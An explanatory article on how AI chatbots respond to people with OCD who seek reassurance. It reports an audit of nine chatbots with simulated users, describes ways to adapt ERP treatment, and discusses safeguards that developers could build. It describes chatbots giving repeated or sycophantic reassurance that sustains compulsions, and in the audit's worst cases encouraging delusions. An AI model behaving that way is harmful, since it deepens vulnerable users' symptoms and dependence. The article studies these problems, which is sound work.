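How much this finding matters depends partly on the scale. A score of 10 meant clearly harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, and another accurate answer about a door handle would seldom seem that harmful. When Weilnhammer and colleagues analysed all 13 dimensions together, the conversations with OCD users leaned towards problems of dependence, avoidance and reassurance, and away from stigma and harm to others. Clinicians would predict these problems, but they were milder than the problems in the chatbots' conversations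 with other users.

The researchers also had 27 doctors rate a sample of 375 exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's automatic scores, and at only 0.41 with one another. Of the ten doctors who named a specialty, none was a psychiatrist, so some of the doctors may not have seen reassurance as a problem in OCD. A reviewer quoted in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) pointed out that people who don't know the psychology of OCD usually respond with reassurance, and asked whether chatbots should do better. The researchers replied that chatbots should, because they are always available and users often treat them as authorities.

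Ten turns is also very short. The woman who asked ChatGPT about plane crashes kept going for two hours, and Hailey's reliance grew over two years. Another reviewer made a similar objection, that some people exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. In response, the researchers extended the conversations that had stopped early to ten turns, and the average score for concerning behaviour rose by only 0.23 points. This doesn't show what would happen on the hundredth turn, or when the user came back the next morning. For the scores of individual turns, the model also rated each exchange without the earlier ones as context, so a fifth identical reassurance could look as harmless as the first. The comparison between OCD and the other conditions avoids this problem because it uses scores for whole conversations.

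Other features of the audit could have made the chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use. The simulated users were told to steer each conversation towards a bad reply, which most patients presumably don't do. The researchers also reached the chatbots through a programming interface rather than the public apps, some of which remember earlier conversations. The nine models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and within the audit the newer chatbots generally did better. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that the chatbots of 2025 were seldom overtly harmful in short conversations with simulated OCD users. But the clinicians' main claim is about what happens to a patient over weeks or months, which scoring a transcript can't measure.

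### Rewriting one reply

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether a single reply could change the rest of a conversation. They took 518 conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, and had a language model rewrite the first such reply to make it safer. They then continued each conversation from both the original and the rewritten reply, and compared the results.

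The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the rewrite. The average difference on the ten-point scale was 0.68 points in the next reply and 0.42 points in the fifth, according to the *Peer Review File*. The University of Oxford announced that intervening early could improve the course of an entire conversation. The experiment supports this, but the improvement was modest given that the replaced replies had scored 7 or more.

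What the result means for OCD is less clear. Conversations with OCD users had the lowest scores, so they presumably supplied few of the 518. The experiment also shows more about the chatbots than about the people using them, because the simulated users had instructions to keep pushing. They pushed slightly less hard after a safer reply, by 0.12 points. A person with OCD might stop asking after a careful reply, or might open a new conversation and try again.

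### Six predictions

None of these studies estimated how many people with OCD seek reassurance from chatbots, and none followed such people over time. Zaboski and colleagues found no study that compared what patients learn from exposure with and without a chatbot's reassurance. Armstrong's report and the German survey, both published later, did not make that comparison either.

Zaboski and colleagues set out six predictions that researchers could test, and for each they specify a result that would count against it.

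| Prediction | Proposed test | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The urge to seek certainty returns faster after reassurance from a chatbot than from a person | Patients record episodes in daily life, and researchers compare the time until the next one | The gap is as long or longer after a chatbot's answer |
| Speed, certainty, specificity and repeatability matter, rather than who or what answers | Vary these four properties separately while keeping the source the same | Varying them makes no difference, or the source still matters when they are equal |
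| Sycophantic replies make it harder for exposure to contradict a fear | During an exposure exercise, give a validating or non-committal reply before the outcome is known | Patients' expectations change equally after either reply |
| Reducing chatbot reassurance helps about as much as reducing family accommodation | Randomly assign patients to ERP with or without response prevention for chatbot use | The addition brings no extra benefit |
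| Chatbot use explains differences in the results of ERP that adherence does not | Record reassurance episodes weekly during treatment, and adjust for homework and adherence in sessions | No association remains after the adjustment |
| The purpose of chatbot use predicts the results of ERP better than the amount | Compare the number of queries and length of sessions with ratings of what the use is for | The amount predicts the results at least as well |

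Experiments that vary the replies, or give a validating one in the middle of an exposure exercise, would come closest to showing cause, because the researchers would decide who got which reply. They could run either experiment in a laboratory within a few weeks. But a single reply from an experimenter may not have the same effect as a chatbot that a patient has consulted every night for a year.

The comparison in daily life would be more realistic but harder to interpret. Zaboski and colleagues would match episodes by the content of the worry and the initial distress, but someone might still turn to a chatbot because their husband had already refused to answer, or because it was three in the morning. Either could affect how soon the urge returned. The weekly records have a similar problem, since a bad week could be the cause of extra questions rather than their result.

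Zaboski and colleagues regard the test of their central premise as whether patients' purpose in using a chatbot predicts the results of treatment better than the amount they use it. If the number of queries predicted results just as well, there would be less reason to ask patients what they use a chatbot for. The test depends on an interview that the group is still developing, and they don't yet know whether two clinicians using it would give the same patient similar ratings.

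The randomised trial would matter most to patients, but as described it can't fully test the prediction. It has no group in which families reduce their accommodation, so it could show that cutting chatbot reassurance helps, but not that it helps as much as reducing family accommodation. A negative result would also be ambiguous, because ordinary ERP already teaches patients to resist seeking reassurance, and some may apply this to chatbots without being told. The extra treatment would then add little even if the chatbot had been doing harm.

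## Changes to treatment and to chatbots

Some patients already ask chatbots for reassurance between therapy sessions, so their therapists have to decide what to do before anyone runs these trials. Zaboski and colleagues suggest adapting ERP, mostly by handling the chatbot the way therapists already handle a relative who answers too many questions. They say every step still needs to be evaluated, and as of September 2026, nobody had tested whether patients would accept the steps or get better by following them.

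### Asking and keeping a log

Patients may not mention their chatbot use. Some think everyone uses ChatGPT this way, some are ashamed, and some don't know that it could affect their treatment. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes sending more than 100 clinicians a case much like that of a man with OCD who has left his support group and talks to a chatbot for hours every night. Most were curious, but many did not ask how much he used the chatbot or when. Torous suggests asking about both, as well as which chatbot the patient uses, what they discuss with it, how they feel afterwards, what it has replaced and whether they would share a transcript.

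The most useful questions about reassurance seeking are probably about what happens after the chatbot answers. In the interview that Zaboski and colleagues are developing, the interviewer asks whether an answer usually settles the matter and how the patient knows when to stop. The interviewer also records hours of use but leaves them out of the score, so heavy use for work doesn't count as a symptom.

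The patient then keeps a log of what set off each episode, what they asked, how they felt afterwards and what they did next. The log gives the therapist a baseline and lets the patient see how long the relief lasts.

### A plan for a fear of illness

Suppose the man who asked his partner every evening about a brain tumour now asks a chatbot instead. (The case is imaginary, but the steps come from Zaboski and colleagues.) For the first week he only keeps the log. On Tuesday at 10:40 p.m. he feels pressure behind one eye and asks whether tumours cause pain on one side. His anxiety falls from 80 to 35 out of 100, but 25 minutes later it is back at 75, and he asks whether the answer still applies at his age. By the end of the week he has asked 31 questions, and the relief has seldom lasted half an hour.

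Before he cuts down, he and his doctor write a short list of symptoms that need urgent attention, such as a sudden severe headache, a seizure or new weakness on one side. If he has one of these, he calls for medical help without consulting the chatbot first. He follows the plan for his usual headaches.

| Step | What he does | Prediction he tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One question | Asks once, reads the answer and closes the chat | "One answer won't be enough, and I'll be awake all night" |
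| No rephrasing | Doesn't reword the question, regenerate the answer or reread old chats | "If I left out a detail, I won't be able to think about anything else" |
| Delay | Waits ten minutes before asking, then an hour, then until morning | "The fear will keep rising until I ask" |
| Deciding first | Decides whether to go to work with a headache, and only then asks | "I can't make this decision by myself" |
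| Deciding alone | Makes the same decision without asking, and later a harder one, such as whether to go on a remote walking holiday | "I won't be able to bear not knowing if I was right" |

After each step, he and his therapist compare the prediction with what happened. He still gets an answer in the early steps, so they only partly prevent the compulsion. They resemble the "judicious use" of safety behaviours, and make sense only if he eventually gives up the answer too. He may learn more from the delay than from the single question, because he could notice the fear fading before he has asked anything.

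He may also move his questions to a search engine, a forum or back to his partner, which Zaboski and colleagues call symptom migration, so the log has to cover these as well. The plan does not restrict other uses of the chatbot. If he relies on it to draft emails or organise his work, taking that away would create another problem without treating the original one.

Sometimes he won't know whether a question counts as reassurance seeking. Sheppard Pratt's *ChatOCD*, a guide by a therapist at an American psychiatric hospital, recommends pausing before typing to ask whether the question feels urgent, whether he is trying to get rid of a feeling, and whether that feeling is closer to distress than to curiosity. Answering mostly yes suggests a compulsion. But he would also answer yes to all three in a real medical emergency, so he needs the list he made with his doctor.

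### Instructions that withhold reassurance

Many chatbots accept standing instructions, which shape their replies across conversations. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that patients use them to tell the chatbot to decline requests for reassurance or refer repeated questions to the therapist. The man with headaches might write:

> I have OCD and I'm in treatment for a fear of brain tumours. If I ask about my usual headaches, don't estimate the odds or tell me I'm fine. Say that this may be reassurance seeking and suggest that I return to what I was doing. If I describe a new or much worse symptom, ignore the rule above and tell me what medical care I need.

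Sheppard Pratt offers a standing instruction for chatbots, suggested by ChatGPT, that rules out reassurance, certainty and probability estimates but makes no exception for physical symptoms. That may suit someone who fears having hit a pedestrian, but it could be risky for someone with a fear of illness who asks about chest pain.

Current models follow instructions imperfectly, and the Sheppard Pratt therapist warns that patients may need to repeat them. A sufficiently distressed patient can also open a new session without the instructions. Zaboski and colleagues worry that setting up and testing the chatbot could itself become a compulsion. The man might ask about tumours just to see whether the block still works, and then read whatever comes back. In a similar case from the forum posts that Barkhuff collected, a user wanted perfect replies and spent so long making sure the prompts left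 nothing out that the anxiety caused stomach aches.

Patients who name their diagnosis in a chatbot's settings should assume that the company stores it, and some settings may be available only to people who pay. For these reasons, Zaboski and colleagues put the graded steps first and treat the settings as an extra.

### Changing the chatbot itself

Standing instructions help only people who know they have a problem. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75% of OCD cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed, and argues that developers should build in safeguards for everyone. Barkhuff proposes three safeguards but did not test them. Chatbots would stop answering repeated questions, pause conversations that have gone on for hours, and adapt their replies to common types of obsession.

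A chatbot has to recognise repeated questions before it can stop answering them. Comparing words can miss a repeat, because someone who asked whether a mole is cancerous may next ask about its border or last summer's sunburn. A language model can compare meanings, but it also has to guess why the person is asking again. Someone who asks twice about a medicine may have misread the dose, and would go without an answer they need if the chatbot mistook the question for a compulsive one. If the chatbot misses a compulsive repeat, the person gets more reassurance, as they do now.

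Even a good detector of compulsive reassurance seeking could raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of health conversations involve this behavior, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of its warnings would be mistaken. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same problem with rare mental health emergencies, where detecting a useful share means tolerating some false positives. A chatbot should therefore respond to repetition in a way that does little harm when the detector is wrong, which is a reason not to refuse outright.

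Long sessions are much easier to detect, since the system only needs a clock or a message count. ChatGPT has had a mild safeguard against them since August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that asks whether "this is a good time for a break", with a button to keep chatting. The announcement doesn't report whether the pop-up affects how long people stay. An enforced pause would do more to interrupt the woman who asked about plane crashes for two hours, but it would also interrupt someone preparing for an exam or looking for help in a crisis. And a limit of an hour or two would miss Ashton, the teenager in the teaching case, whose conversation about his mole took fourteen minutes.

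After several questions about the same fear, a chatbot could also point out that its answers don't seem to be settling the worry, and ask whether the person wants new information or help with the feeling. It would need to detect both the repetition and some sign of distress. If it misjudged the situation, someone with a real medical problem could feel dismissed, but they could still correct the chatbot and get an answer. If it failed to notice the pattern, the conversation would continue as it does now. Pointing out the pattern may be the best option for people with undiagnosed OCD, because the chatbot can describe what they are doing without diagnosing them, and mention that effective treatment exists. Some would probably start asking repeatedly whether they have OCD, and the chatbot would have to recognise that as part of the same pattern.

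A chatbot could also answer fully once and then decline to repeat the answer. *ChatOCD* describes a similar approach in therapy, in which the therapist explains early in treatment that intrusive thoughts are common and later meets requests for the same reassurance with a joke. The chatbot would need to recognise whether a question contains anything new. If the man with headaches writes that his arm has gone weak, refusing to answer could delay urgent care, so a new symptom should always get a new answer. People with health anxiety often notice new symptoms, so this exception would still allow a lot of repeated reassurance, but one more reassuring answer does much less harm than a missed stroke. The refusal also needs careful wording, because "I've already told you it's harmless" repeats the reassurance.

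Adapting replies to the type of obsession requires the hardest judgement. According to Sheppard Pratt, chatbots tend to reassure people that thoughts about harm, sex or identity are normal, and people with OCD may then ask for that reassurance repeatedly. But a chatbot that treated every thought of suicide or violence as an obsession could miss someone in danger. Zaboski and colleagues tell clinicians to assess unwanted thoughts of harm separately from suicidal thinking, and a chatbot would have to make the same distinction from text alone.

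All of these methods work less well when someone starts a new chat for each question. With memory, a chatbot could notice that a person has asked about the same mole on twelve evenings, but the company would then hold a record of that person's fears, some of them shameful. Privacy was a common obsession in the posts Barkhuff analysed. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, and several were also troubled by privacy. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can turn memory off or use a temporary chat. Either option protects their privacy but can also hide the repetition. Patients and their therapists could instead agree to switch on a feature that detects repeated questions, much as families agree in treatment to stop giving reassurance. This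 would respect patients' wishes but wouldn't reach anyone without a diagnosis.

### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's October 2025 update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, but this estimate doesn't measure what happened to the people who received the replies. The update did not focus on OCD or reassurance seeking. OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for signs such as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. That definition would exclude someone like Ashton, who sought reassurance without feeling attached to his chatbot.

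OpenAI's tests of health answers have a similar gap. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and advice to seek care among the qualities that doctors' scoring guides assess. A correct answer to the twentieth question about a mole could score well on all of these. The doctors also faulted replies that failed to ask for necessary context. That is sensible in most conversations, but when Ashton's chatbot asked for more detail, he sent another photograph.

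Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began offering to American adults in July 2026, lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data. With permission, ChatGPT can use this information in any conversation. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI. Better information about the patient could make the first answer more useful and give the person less reason to ask again. The connected data could also give someone with health anxiety new numbers to ask about every day. The launch announcement discusses accuracy, privacy and permissions, but not repeated reassurance.

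In an August 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that it wants people to leave ChatGPT having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a good sign. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly to judge whether the product is useful. By that measure, someone who came back every night with the same fear would look like a satisfied user. The announcement also said that ChatGPT should not tell people whether to leave a boyfriend, but should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons. This is reasonable for most users, but for someone with obsessive doubts about a relationship, weighing the pros and cons may be the compulsion.

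Anthropic has measured sycophancy more directly. Its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and Anthropic reports improvements in other subjects as well. But a less sycophantic chatbot can still give accurate reassurance. Neither company's figures show whether people with OCD or health anxiety now ask for reassurance less often.

### Useful help, and when it ends

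A chatbot can also help with treatment. Sheppard Pratt suggests using one to explain the obsessive-compulsive cycle, come up with exposure exercises, write a script about a feared event for the patient to read, or make a printable log. A chatbot can't reliably tell whether a patient is performing mental compulsions or merely enduring an exercise. A therapist got these lists of strengths and weaknesses by asking an AI and condensed them, so they are suggestions from practice that aren't backed by a trial.

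Mokhtar and colleagues interviewed adults with OCD between May and December 2024. The participants mostly accepted AI as an aid under a clinician's supervision, and one thought it would be good at writing ERP scripts. Many worried about accuracy and didn't want it to replace their therapist. One valued being able to hear from an expert, during a flare-up, that their thoughts didn't mean they were insane. The researchers recognise that this may be comforting partly because it is reassurance. The interview guide had only one question about AI, and the technology the participants were commenting on is now two years old.

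Developers have also built chatbots specifically for therapy. Otis, an early one for health anxiety, ran on Facebook Messenger in New Zealand during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management* (Goonesekera and Donkin, 2022) describes a 14-day programme of five to ten minutes a day, which included an exposure exercise. Otis followed a script, and users mostly chose from prepared replies. Among the 29 people who completed the study, health anxiety did not fall significantly by the end of the programme (*P* = .55) or twelve weeks later (*P* = .08). General anxiety and quality of life improved, but the study had no control group, so it can't show that Otis caused the improvements.

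Otis was poorly suited to giving endless reassurance because it offered one module a day, gave the same response to many different replies, and left users with only a link to crisis lines when the programme ended. Chatbots that generate their own text are more flexible, and trials of AI chatbots have found some benefit for other conditions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors, cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants. Symptoms of depression improved by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, but no substantial effect remained three months later. These results concern general symptoms, so they don't show whether such a chatbot would help or harm someone who seeks reassurance compulsively.

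For any product, Zaboski and colleagues suggest distinguishing help from reassurance by whether the person stops when a task is done or when they reach a certain feeling. A patient who asks for ten exposure ideas, picks three and closes the chat has finished a task. If she keeps revising the list until it feels "just right", she is probably using it for reassurance, even though every item on it is therapeutic.

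Zaboski and colleagues also consider whether the doubt that an exposure should provoke remains afterwards, whether the patient is learning to manage without the chatbot, and whether the use follows the treatment plan. They don't yet know whether these distinguish cases reliably. Stopping for the wrong reason is a concern regardless of the other considerations, but stopping at the right point isn't always enough. Hailey, in Armstrong's case report, could finish with ChatGPT each time she sent a work email, but she still lost confidence in her own writing.
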